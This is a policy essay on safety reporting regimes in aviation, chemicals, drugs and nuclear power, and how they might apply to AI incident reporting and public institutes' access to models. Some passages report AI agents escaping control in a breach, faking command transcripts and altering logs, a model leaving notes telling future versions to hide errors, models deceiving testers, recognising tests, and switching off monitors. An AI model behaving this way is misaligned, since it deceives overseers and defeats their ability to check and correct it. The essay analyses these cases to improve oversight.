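For example, suppose a mechanic misreads a badly printed table, tightens a bolt too little and reports it the next morning. If he were punished, his colleagues would learn to keep quiet about their mistakes, and the table would stay in use. Suppose another mechanic signs for an inspection he never carried out. If he were let off because he later reported it, everyone would learn that they could skip inspections without being punished.

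Someone has to decide whether each report qualifies for protection from punishment, and people will not trust the promise unless they trust whoever decides. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began at American Airlines in 1994, the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union sign an agreement. An employee reports a problem to the airline's programme within a set time, and a review committee with a member from each party decides whether to accept the report. It rejects reports that involve deliberate rule-breaking, intentional disregard for safety, crime, substance abuse or falsification. If it accepts a report, the employee is protected from action against their licence and from discipline by the airline, but may have to take more training.

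By March 2025, 262 operators were running 767 of these programmes, often with separate ones for pilots, mechanics and other groups. ASAP keeps reports closer to the people who can fix a problem than ASRS does. It also gives the regulator a seat on the committee, which suggests that regulators can sometimes be trusted with a confession. The signed agreement and the union's presence seem to reassure people who report, as NASA's independence does in ASRS, though only in part.

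### MITRE and the airlines' data

Employees can report only what they notice. Airlines therefore also run flight-data monitoring programmes, which collect measurements such as speed, altitude and engine settings from routine flights. Software searches the data for patterns that suggest trouble, such as aircraft repeatedly approaching one runway too fast. The individual crews may not have seen a problem and so filed no report.

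These programmes are voluntary in the United States. Under FAA rules, an airline with an approved programme gives the agency combined data, which the agency does not use to punish the airline or its crews except for criminal or deliberate acts. International standards require monitoring for large airliners but also call for it to be non-punitive. A government can therefore make companies collect safety data while restricting how anyone uses it against them.

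One airline's data may contain too few cases to reveal a pattern, as United's did in 1974. Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has addressed this by combining data from many airlines. The FAA pays for much of the work, but the non-profit research organisation MITRE holds and analyses the airlines' proprietary data under agreements that limit its use. MITRE combines employee reports and flight recordings with other data, such as radar tracks and weather. Each airline can compare itself with the average without seeing a named competitor's figures. Groups of officials and industry experts use the results to decide what to fix.

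If the United near miss happened today, the airline would still have its pilots' report, and MITRE could also look for the same steep descent in other airlines' recordings. It might find that a dozen crews had misunderstood the approach, eleven of them without realising it.

NASA and MITRE are aviation's closest equivalents to a public research institute that receives a frontier AI developer's findings. Both have technical staff and turn sensitive material into lessons for the whole industry, and neither can fine an airline. MITRE is the closer match because it receives data from companies, while NASA receives reports from individuals. An AI institute would mostly want test results and agent logs, which belong to companies. MITRE can also check a report against recordings and radar data, which NASA's analysts rarely do.

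MITRE is a private body, and the airlines' agreements restrict what it can pass to the FAA. The British and American AI institutes, however, are parts of government, so a developer might reasonably ask what would stop a minister or an enforcement agency from demanding its files. An institute director's promise alone would be weaker than the protections airlines have, so a new scheme would probably need a statute or a binding agreement.

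Confidentiality persuaded companies to contribute to ASIAS, but it also made the data less useful to the regulator. In 2013 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA's own inspectors, who visited airlines and looked for hazards, had only limited access to the data.

### An ASRS for AI companies

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted an attempt to build a similar system for AI. On 4 August, contributors from Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and other organisations published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a model. The contributors belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had 120 member organisations by the time of the announcement at the Black Hat security conference, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE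 Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*.

SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. Reviewers would examine the model, its safeguards, tools and monitoring, and the people running it, since a failure in any of these can let an agent escape. The exchange could then publish tests and detection rules for other companies to run on their own systems. Companies could use these more directly than a written warning like the one United gave its pilots.

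Under the draft deadlines TinyFish lists, a company would notify the affected organisation immediately and exposed customers within 72 hours. It would submit a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days and provide an account of the repairs within 90 days. The company would also have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps and tool use, the credentials involved and any human intervention. It would have to report even if its agent or staff had believed the environment was a simulation.

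SAFE offers companies little in return for accepting these demanding terms. As TinyFish points out, it has no independent body to hold the data and offers no immunity from enforcement or other legal protection. The draft leaves regulators and injured parties with all their legal rights, so the detailed log that a company keeps for SAFE could become evidence in a lawsuit. An industry alliance could not have offered immunity, because only a legislature or an enforcement agency can give up the state's power to punish.

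Some of the difficulty comes from applying ASRS to events it would exclude. Accascina's mistake hurt nobody. If an agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim needs to know at once, and SAFE rightly has the developer tell the victim first. But this means the developer alerts the party most likely to sue it before filing its confidential report. An event like the Hugging Face breach, which caused real damage and may raise questions of criminal law, would probably get no protection under rules like NASA's. SAFE's promise of confidential learning suits near misses better than events that cause harm.

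Accascina's main objection is about who runs the exchange. Under the draft, governments and standards bodies can take part only as "non-controlling observers", and he finds no equivalent of NASA in it. He worries that companies close to the leading AI markets will decide what counts as an incident before anyone else has a say. He would keep the reports confidential but publish the lessons by default. The company involved could correct errors and point out real dangers in publishing, but it could not decide alone whether to publish. He suggests a role for the OECD and UN bodies. A national AI institute could also hold the reports, at least for companies in its own country, and would be better equipped technically to understand them.

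### The White House discussion of legal relief

Governments can offer the protection that SAFE lacks, and in November 2026 President Trump's AI task force discussed offering it. Press accounts differ on whom the task force wanted to protect.

Members of the task force met on 12 November and discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to an official statement reported by Reuters and carried by CNA. The statement covered AI developers separately. Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, described progress on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents, but the statement did not link these standards to any legal relief.

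Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper, gave a different account, citing Bloomberg and an unnamed administration official. It reported that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. The newspaper described this as a change of approach towards the developers.

Later accounts support the first version. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Agencies would give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, and would protect infrastructure operators from punitive action. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*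 provides the clearest evidence. It quotes a passage about "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", meaning companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

The relief was therefore most likely meant for victims of AI-powered attacks, including infrastructure firms. An AI developer might qualify if someone attacked its own network. Only the secondhand Bloomberg version suggests that a developer might also get relief after its agent attacked someone else.

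Protecting victims from penalties could still expose developers' failures. A power company that no longer feared a penalty for weak defences would be more willing to report an intrusion, and investigators might trace it to a developer's AI agent. Such reports would supply some of the outside witnesses that aviation has and AI mostly lacks, but they would not reveal findings known only inside the developer.

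The recommendation also had limited legal effect. It asked agencies to hold back but did not bind the courts, so customers and shareholders could still sue. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) noted that the official statement did not make clear how any new protection would fit with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law already protects some sharing of information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December.

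Other politicians wanted to increase developers' liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). In October, the task force had told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The privacy group EPIC objected to a separate Senate proposal to limit technology firms' liability (*Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*). A reader replying to Accascina's article thought immunity for AI providers would be a "hard sell" after that summer's escapes.

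### Protecting a company instead of a pilot

That reader's doubt concerns the weakest part of the analogy. ASRS protects individuals, while SAFE's critics and the supporters of liability relief mostly want to protect companies.

A pilot gains nothing from an honest mistake and may die from it, but a company can profit from carelessness, for example by releasing a model before its monitoring system is finished. If an agent then escapes unnoticed, the escape was inadvertent, but the decision to release without the monitor was deliberate. ASRS's test of whether a violation was inadvertent is therefore much harder to apply to months of meetings about budgets and release dates than to a pilot's few seconds of confusion.

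Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline or manufacturer can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation. The company must normally report the violation before the FAA discovers it, stop it immediately and make a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. This is a better precedent for AI developers than the ASRS waiver, because the company has to fix the problem as well as admit it.

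Protecting companies that report their own violations has also gone badly wrong. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for more than a week, and an FAA supervisor who was too close to the airline allowed this. When the airline inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in several. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million. The airline was supposed to be protected only if it stopped the violation, but the supervisor did not enforce that condition. This risk would be greater in an AI scheme, because an official can ground an aircraft and inspect its fuselage but may not be able to tell whether a developer has fixed a model.

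Confidentiality is also harder to provide for companies. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a pilot's name and employer from a report hides their identity well. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. A report about an unreleased model with unusual abilities, or about an agent that escaped from a particular kind of test, might identify the developer to anyone in the field. An institute could combine several reports before publishing, as MITRE does with airlines, but with so few contributors it would have to wait longer or publish less detail.

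The value of a waiver also depends on the penalty it removes. Pilots want the stamped strip because the FAA can take away their licences. Where the law does not require a developer to report a dangerous test result and sets no penalty for having one, the state has little to waive. The developer is more likely to fear bad publicity, a lawsuit or a delayed release, and a regulator's promise not to impose a fine prevents none of these. ASRS developed alongside compulsory rules and still depends on them. A confidential scheme for AI without such rules would lack the pressure they create.

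Protecting individual AI engineers would follow the aviation model more closely. An engineer may know that a monitor failed or that a manager ignored a warning, even if the company would rather not report it. Engineers have no government licence to lose, but they fear being fired or accused of breaking a confidentiality agreement, so they would need protection from their employer more than from the state. One way to provide it, based on ASAP, is a standing agreement between the developer, its staff and a public institute that bars the company from punishing honest reports. However, few AI engineers belong to a union, so it is unclear who would sign for them or defend them on the review committee.

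## The case for reporting research findings as well as incidents

Aviation safety reports mostly follow something that went wrong, such as a jammed aileron or a misheard clearance. A frontier AI developer often learns of a danger before anything goes wrong, because it tests its models before releasing them. Supporters of reporting findings think these test results are the most useful safety information a developer has, and that the law should require developers to share them with public bodies. They cite as precedents laws on chemicals, pesticides, drug trials and nuclear components that require companies to tell the government what their own research shows, even if the product has not yet hurt anyone.

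The main advantage of reporting research findings is that officials can act before a model causes harm. If a developer reports that its model can break into corporate networks unaided, officials can warn banks and power companies before the release. An incident report about the same ability would arrive after the first break-in. Every customer of a released model uses the same weights, so a flaw that the developer found in testing reaches all of them on the first day.

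The danger can also begin before release. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that someone could steal a model during development, or the model could escape its developer's control. They therefore want auditing and monitoring to start at the earliest stages of development.

Some harms never produce an incident. Lung cancer appears decades after the first cigarette, and no single case proves the cause. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly stressed the uncertainty. A duty to report incidents would have done little about this, but a duty to report research might have exposed what the companies knew. Oil companies did something similar with climate change. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the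 public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues think frontier AI developers likewise hold the fullest information about the risks of their own products, though they don't claim that AI companies have the same motives, and they note that many have published safety frameworks.

### Four duties to report what the research shows

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in force since January 1977, is the broadest of the four American duties. Anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately" inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) interprets "immediately" as within 30 calendar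 days of obtaining the information. In an emergency, such as a dangerous spill, the company should telephone as soon as it knows.

Whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is. For cancer, birth defects or death, the guidance gives likelihood little weight, and it is enough that the chemical is on the market. The company may not weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk. It also should not wait for conclusive proof, because even preliminary results from an unfinished study can be reportable. The definitions also cover chemicals made only for product research and development, which are roughly comparable to AI models a developer uses only in-house.

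The guidance also makes it hard for managers to avoid knowing. If an employee obtains information and is capable of understanding its significance, the guidance treats the company as having it too. The employee must personally report the information to EPA unless the company has set up and publicised a procedure for passing such information to management. Under that procedure, the company must tell the employee in writing whether it sent a report to EPA. If it did not, it must also tell the employee that the law protects their right to go to EPA themselves. The officers in charge of reporting remain personally liable.

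The pesticide law, FIFRA, is narrower but more precise. Section 6(a)(2) applies to companies that hold a pesticide registration and, for up to five years, to companies that used to hold one. Under eCFR's *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information*, EPA must receive most study results within 30 days of the company learning of them. A new toxicity study is reportable if, compared with all the company's earlier submissions, it shows harm in a different organ, at a lower dose, more often, in another species or by another route of exposure. Some criteria are numerical. For example, a wildlife study is reportable if it finds short-term toxic effects at levels at least 50% lower than earlier studies of similar species did.

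The rule also limits how a company can delay or discard a bad result. The company has up to 90 days to finish analysing a short study and up to a year for a long one. But it must report before the final analysis if an unfinished study has already shown serious effects and the pesticide is the reasonable explanation. It cannot dismiss a result as an error without a written acknowledgement from every author it can reach with reasonable effort.

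Drug companies must report findings while a product is still experimental, so the timing of their duty is the closest to what an AI law would need. Under eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the sponsor of a drug trial must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and every doctor running part of the trial, about serious and unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused. The sponsor must also report laboratory and animal findings, including other researchers', that suggest a significant risk to people. The rule's practical indication of a significant risk is that the finding would ordinarily lead the sponsor to change how it runs the trial or what it tells participants.

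The sponsor has 15 days to report, or seven if the reaction was unexpected and fatal or life-threatening. The seven days run from when the sponsor first receives the information. Under the rule, the 15 days run from when the sponsor decides that the information qualifies, but FDA's summary, *IND application reporting safety reports*, counts them from first receipt. A sponsor that takes a month to decide could therefore meet the rule's deadline after missing the one in the summary.

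Under the drug rule, filing a report is also not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the sponsor can still deny that it did. A similar clause could help AI developers worried about lawsuits. It would protect them less than immunity would, but a legislature could adopt it without excusing anyone's conduct.

In the nuclear industry, eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, known as Part 21, places the duty to report on any director or responsible officer of a firm that builds, owns, operates or supplies components for a regulated nuclear facility, so it covers a valve maker's director as well as a power company's. The duty applies when they have information that reasonably indicates a defect, or a breach of the safety rules, that could create a substantial safety hazard.

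The company normally has 60 days from discovering a problem to evaluate it, then five working days to tell the director or officer. That person must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within two days, according to the eCFR text, and a written report is due within 30 days. A parallel provision in the eCFR lets the director have someone else send the notice but leaves the director responsible for it. Directors who "knowingly and consciously" fail to notify face a civil penalty, according to CustomsMobile's *Failure to notify*, a copy of the penalty rule.

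The fines in the table for chemicals and pesticides come from eCFR's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation*.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (TSCA section 8(e)) | Maker, importer, processor or distributor, and some employees | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | 30 days from obtaining it; at once in an emergency | Up to $49,772 per violation, with each day counting separately |
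| Pesticides (FIFRA section 6(a)(2)) | Current or recent holder of the registration | New adverse results, judged against earlier studies | Usually 30 days from first knowledge | Up to $24,885 per offence |
| Drug trials (21 CFR 312.32) | Sponsor of the trial | A serious unexpected reaction, or research suggesting significant human risk | 15 days; 7 if fatal or life-threatening | None in the rule itself, but the FDA can halt the trial |
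| Nuclear components (10 CFR Part 21) | Director or responsible officer | A defect or breach that could create a substantial safety hazard | 2 days after the director is told, after up to 60 days of evaluation | Civil penalty on the individual for knowing failure |

EPA received 25,222 initial notices under the chemical duty between January 1977 and December 2025, according to the agency's burden estimate, *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. In recent years, about 35 companies have sent about 552 submissions a year. Each submission takes about 50 hours of staff time and costs roughly $5,000, which would be a small burden for a company that trains frontier models.

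EPA screens every notice, but a notice doesn't necessarily lead to regulation. According to the agency, companies reported that they had relabelled products, warned workers or stopped production in response to the data they were submitting. These reports don't establish how often the duty prevented harm. The duty applies only to information a company already has and doesn't require it to look for more. This limit matters for AI, and it is one reason critics fear that such duties discourage testing.

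Too many reports can also be a problem. The FDA issued guidance on drug-trial reports partly to reduce "over-reporting" of events that reveal no real change in risk, according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025). If an AI developer sent a public institute every odd answer its testers had seen, the important findings would be hard to pick out.

### DuPont and PFOA

The best-known breach of the chemical reporting duty concerned PFOA, a compound that DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont about a study that found eye defects in the unborn young of exposed rats. DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers at the plant and found that the chemical had passed from at least one of them to her fetus. DuPont did not send this result to EPA, although section 8(e) had been in force for four years.

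In 1984 the company detected PFOA in public drinking water near the plant. By 1991 it knew of levels above its own guideline for safe exposure, and again it did not report them.

In 1991 EPA began trying to find hidden data of this kind by inviting chemical companies to search their files and submit studies they should have reported earlier, in return for fixed penalties and a cap on what any one company would pay. By 1996 it had settled with 123 companies, so failure to report had been common, but the result on the pregnant workers was still hidden.

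DuPont's internal findings came out because a farmer whose cattle were dying near one of its landfills sued the company in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained internal documents through the court and sent EPA a submission of nearly a thousand pages in March 2001. In 2004 EPA brought a case against DuPont for failing to report, and the company answered that the law had not required it to report the information.

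DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay a civil penalty of $10.25 million and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA called the penalty the largest it had obtained in an administrative case under an environmental law, but it was small relative to DuPont's annual sales of more than $25 billion. An independent panel of scientists later found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay far more than the penalty, about $671 million, to settle some 3,550 claims.

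A better definition of the trigger would probably not have been enough. EPA had already told companies in its 1978 guidance not to wait for conclusive proof, but applying the guidance still took judgement. The blood test showed that the chemical had reached a fetus, not that it had injured one, and a company that wanted to stay silent could rely on that difference. A developer could similarly argue that its model had misled a tester but had not harmed anyone. The duty also included no way to detect a company that stayed silent. This problem is worse for AI, because outsiders cannot sample an unreleased model as they could sample the river, the drinking water and the neighbours' blood once they suspected PFOA.

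### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's failure happened in an industry with far stronger reporting rules. The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could activate it repeatedly.

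Boeing had early evidence that MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the 737 MAX, could be dangerous. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the system and judged the result catastrophic. The company's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Investigators for the House of Representatives' transportation committee later found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA.

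The company then made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Two Boeing pilots who dealt with the FAA on training learned of the extension in November 2016 and did not tell the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots would need. Boeing admitted this in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department. Because the FAA group did not know about the extension, its training report left out MCAS, and so did the manuals and training materials for pilots at U.S. airlines.

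In 2017 Boeing also discovered that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most of the new aircraft. It planned to fix this in a later software update and did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

That crash, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed another 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading had activated MCAS. The 2021 agreement required Boeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. The total included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

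Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Companies seeking or holding approval for a large airliner must now give the FAA "safety critical information" about it. This includes the workings and possible failures of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any failure they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results, along with their safety assessments of the systems involved. If they later discover something that would materially alter what they submitted, they must report that too. A knowing violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, and the FAA must revoke the pilot's licence of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about this information on a company's behalf.

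These duties cover what the company knows about its design, whereas under the FAA's older rule on defects, the manufacturer reports a fault only after deciding that it is reportable. An AI law could copy these duties fairly directly. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to describe any way it knows the model can act without instruction, the safeguards against this, and the tests in which those safeguards failed. It would have to update the description as it learned more.

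The Boeing case also shows that disclosure does not guarantee action. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about MCAS and ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions. In December 2018, it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. A public research institute with no power to issue orders would have been even less likely to prevent it.

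### The American attempt to compel AI test results

For about a year, the US government required AI developers to report findings of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to demand information from companies developing the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government require information from companies to assess the industries that national defence depends on, so the administration didn't have to ask Congress for a new law.

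The order's threshold was 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and it covered companies that were training such a model or intended to. A covered company had to report its training activities, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. It also had to describe what it had done to reduce the risks those tests revealed. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report that too.

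Companies were starting to report by the end of January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*. Industry groups complained that a government review process would slow innovation, although the order required companies to submit information, not to wait for approval. A department spokesperson would not say which companies had to report, so outsiders could not check whether all of them had complied.

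In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reporting regular. Companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any covered activity under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, including about red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies at first. Under the 1950 law, wilfully refusing to answer could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, but the possibility of prison might persuade its executives to comply.

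The proposal avoided the hardest problem in the chemical and pesticide laws, which is that the company must decide whether a result is alarming enough to report. Instead, the size of the model and the calendar date determined when a company reported. But a worrying test result in early January might not reach the bureau until the middle of May, after the April notification and the 30 days for answering questions. A workable law would probably need both a regular report and a short deadline for urgent findings.

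The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He described the order as a barrier to innovation, and three days later he told agencies to review their actions under it. The order ended too early to show whether officials could have made good use of the results, or how many dangerous findings the companies would have disclosed. It did show how easily a new president can end a reporting duty created by executive order, whereas the chemical duty is a statute and has lasted almost 50 years. The European Union and California have since put narrower duties into law, including requirements to send model reports to EU officials and summaries of internal risk assessments to the state.

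### What would count as a significant finding

Toxicologists can write precise triggers because they have largely agreed on how to measure harm. They give animals a known dose, compare them with an undosed control group, and count the effects. The median lethal dose, for example, is the dose that kills half the animals in a test. If a new study puts that dose far below the earlier figure, the company and EPA will interpret the result in roughly the same way.

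Even so, this precision has limits. When EPA proposed changes to its chemical guidance in 1993, many of the 49 companies and trade associations that commented asked for more "bright lines" between what they had to report and what they did not. Three decades later, 3M told the agency that parts of the guidance were confusing or out of date, and EPA promised to clarify how companies should report results from newer testing methods.

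AI testing is much less settled. Bommasani and colleagues described current methods in 2025 as "nascent and ad hoc", without the rigour of fields that have longer experience. Tests of whether a model deceives people are particularly hard. If a model tells a tester that it has checked a piece of code when it hasn't, it might have lost track of what it had done, or it might have recognised that it had skipped the check and hidden the fact. The false statement is the same in both cases. The model's reasoning text may help to tell them apart, but it is not always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

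Researchers can still count such behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published results from tests in which a model could secretly break rules or withhold information. OpenAI's o3 model did so in 13% of cases before training designed to prevent it and in 0.4% afterwards. But unlike animals in a toxicity study, the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and this recognition was found to make them behave better. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

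A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest, but a high score still shows that the model can deceive its testers. A reporting trigger needs only the evidence from high scores. The pesticide rule is similar in that it requires companies to report adverse results and does not treat a clean study as proof of safety.

An AI reporting rule could also borrow the pesticide rule's comparisons with earlier studies. A developer would run the same deception tests on each new model and report if the model deceived its testers more often than its predecessor, in a new kind of task, or after less provocation, which would be the equivalent of harm at a lower dose. Suppose the previous model lied about its work in 4 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 31. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large, so the developer would have a reportable result without anyone having to decide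 what the model "intended".

The developer controls the test, which weakens this approach. A small change in the instructions could bring the result back down from 31 to 4, and a developer might make such a change for good reasons or bad ones. An outside body would have to set some of the tests in advance and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. It would also have to replace those tests as models learned to recognise them. Unlike standard toxicology tests, which can stay in use for decades, a deception test might be useless within a year.

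For findings that no standard test covers, the drug-trial rule offers a more practical criterion. If a result led the developer to retrain the model, delay its release, restrict who could use it or add a new safeguard, the developer evidently thought it significant and should report it. This criterion would miss a developer that sees an alarming result and does nothing. A provision like the one in the pesticide rule, which makes the conclusions of a company's own experts reportable, could narrow this gap. If the researcher who ran a test concluded in writing that the model had deliberately misled her, that conclusion would be reportable whether or not her managers agreed.

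A careful developer and institute could probably work with these triggers, but nobody outside the developer can repeat the 1,000 runs on an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access.

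## The case for giving public institutes access to the models

Supporters of model access would pair any duty to report with a right for an outside body to reproduce the developer's findings. Without that right, an institute told that a model lied in 31 of 1,000 runs can ask about the result, but it can't repeat the test or see how the model behaves on tasks the test left out.

Access would probably improve the reports too. A developer that knows an institute may rerun any of its tests has a reason to describe them accurately, even if the institute has time for only a few. Institute staff who work with a model directly may also find something the developer missed or chose not to mention.

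California has adopted part of this reasoning in its frontier AI law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. How much those bodies can verify depends on what they are allowed to examine.

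### What each kind of access can confirm

Anyone who can prompt a released model can check findings about what the public can get it to do. If a developer reports that its filters block requests for help with nerve agents, an institute can try several thousand rewordings and see whether any get through. A refusal reveals little about the model's abilities, though, because the model may refuse a request it could have answered.

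The institute needs a version of the model with the safeguards off to check a finding about dangerous capabilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, received a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up the model's harness, the software that connects it to tools. A capable model can score poorly if its tools are badly configured, so an institute that couldn't match the developer's setup might wrongly conclude that the developer had exaggerated the finding.

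Access to a model's reasoning traces helps evaluators detect deception and cheating. A model that fails a test may lack the ability or may be holding back, and its answer looks the same in both cases. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. Even with this access, METR's confidence in its assessment depended partly on OpenAI's own answers to a checklist of questions.

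Access to the weights lets an institute train the model further, to see how much more dangerous a thief could make it. It also lets researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They can look for a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and run the test again. This could help show how much of the improvement in the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiments came from test recognition. The methods are still immature, so a negative result would not rule out test recognition as a cause.

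Training checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, let an institute check where a behaviour came from. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An institute could not tell from the finished model alone when this began, but with the checkpoints and training records it could find the stage at which the notes appeared and see whether the runs containing them had scored higher. Some findings exist only as a trend across checkpoints. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which, as training went on, models increasingly favoured what their grader would reward over what users asked for.

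An institute needs agent logs to check almost any claim about an incident inside the company, including a claim that there were none. But the logs may be unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents in the Hugging Face breach learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. More than 7% of the transcripts that Greenblatt and his colleagues studied contained false outputs of this kind, though the ones they saw were crude and easy to notice. The agents also altered some action logs, but not the ones from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. An institute therefore has to know how the company made a log and whether the agents could have accessed it.

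### How many runs a check takes

An institute with access to the right version of a model may still not see what the developer saw. Suppose a developer reports that its model, given a long coding task, switches off the monitoring software once in every 1,000 runs. If the institute repeats the task 100 times, it has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing the behaviour.

If a behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000, the institute needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). It would expect to see the behaviour about three times in those runs, which is enough to confirm that it happens but not to estimate its rate precisely. Estimating the rate to within 25% either way would take roughly 60,000 runs.

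An institute that ran the test 100 times and never saw the model switch off the monitor could not conclude that the developer's finding was wrong or that the model was safe. The true rate could still be almost 3%, about 30 times the rate the developer reported. Even the reported rate is serious at the scale on which companies use these models. If customers started a million such tasks a day, the model would switch off the monitor about 1,000 times a day.

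Another method needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power but requires more access. The developer can hand over the log of a run in which the model switched off the monitor, and the institute can restart the model from the moment before. If the model switches off the monitor again in one restart out of five, 14 restarts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This would confirm the behaviour, although the institute still wouldn't know how often the model reaches that situation. The institute needs the log, the exact version of the model and the same tools, so the method won't work if the developer has kept only a summary of the run.

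### What the institutes can examine now

The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. OpenAI confirmed in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked with both the American and the British institute. It also said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch.

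OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the British institute versions of its models without guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. The institute used these to look for ways around the protections against biological misuse. CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

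This is good evidence that institutes can find things developers have missed. But both examples concern the defences of products that OpenAI was releasing to the public, and the company and the institute wanted much the same thing. OpenAI would have more reason to refuse a request for the logs of an embarrassing internal failure, and neither institute could force it to hand them over.

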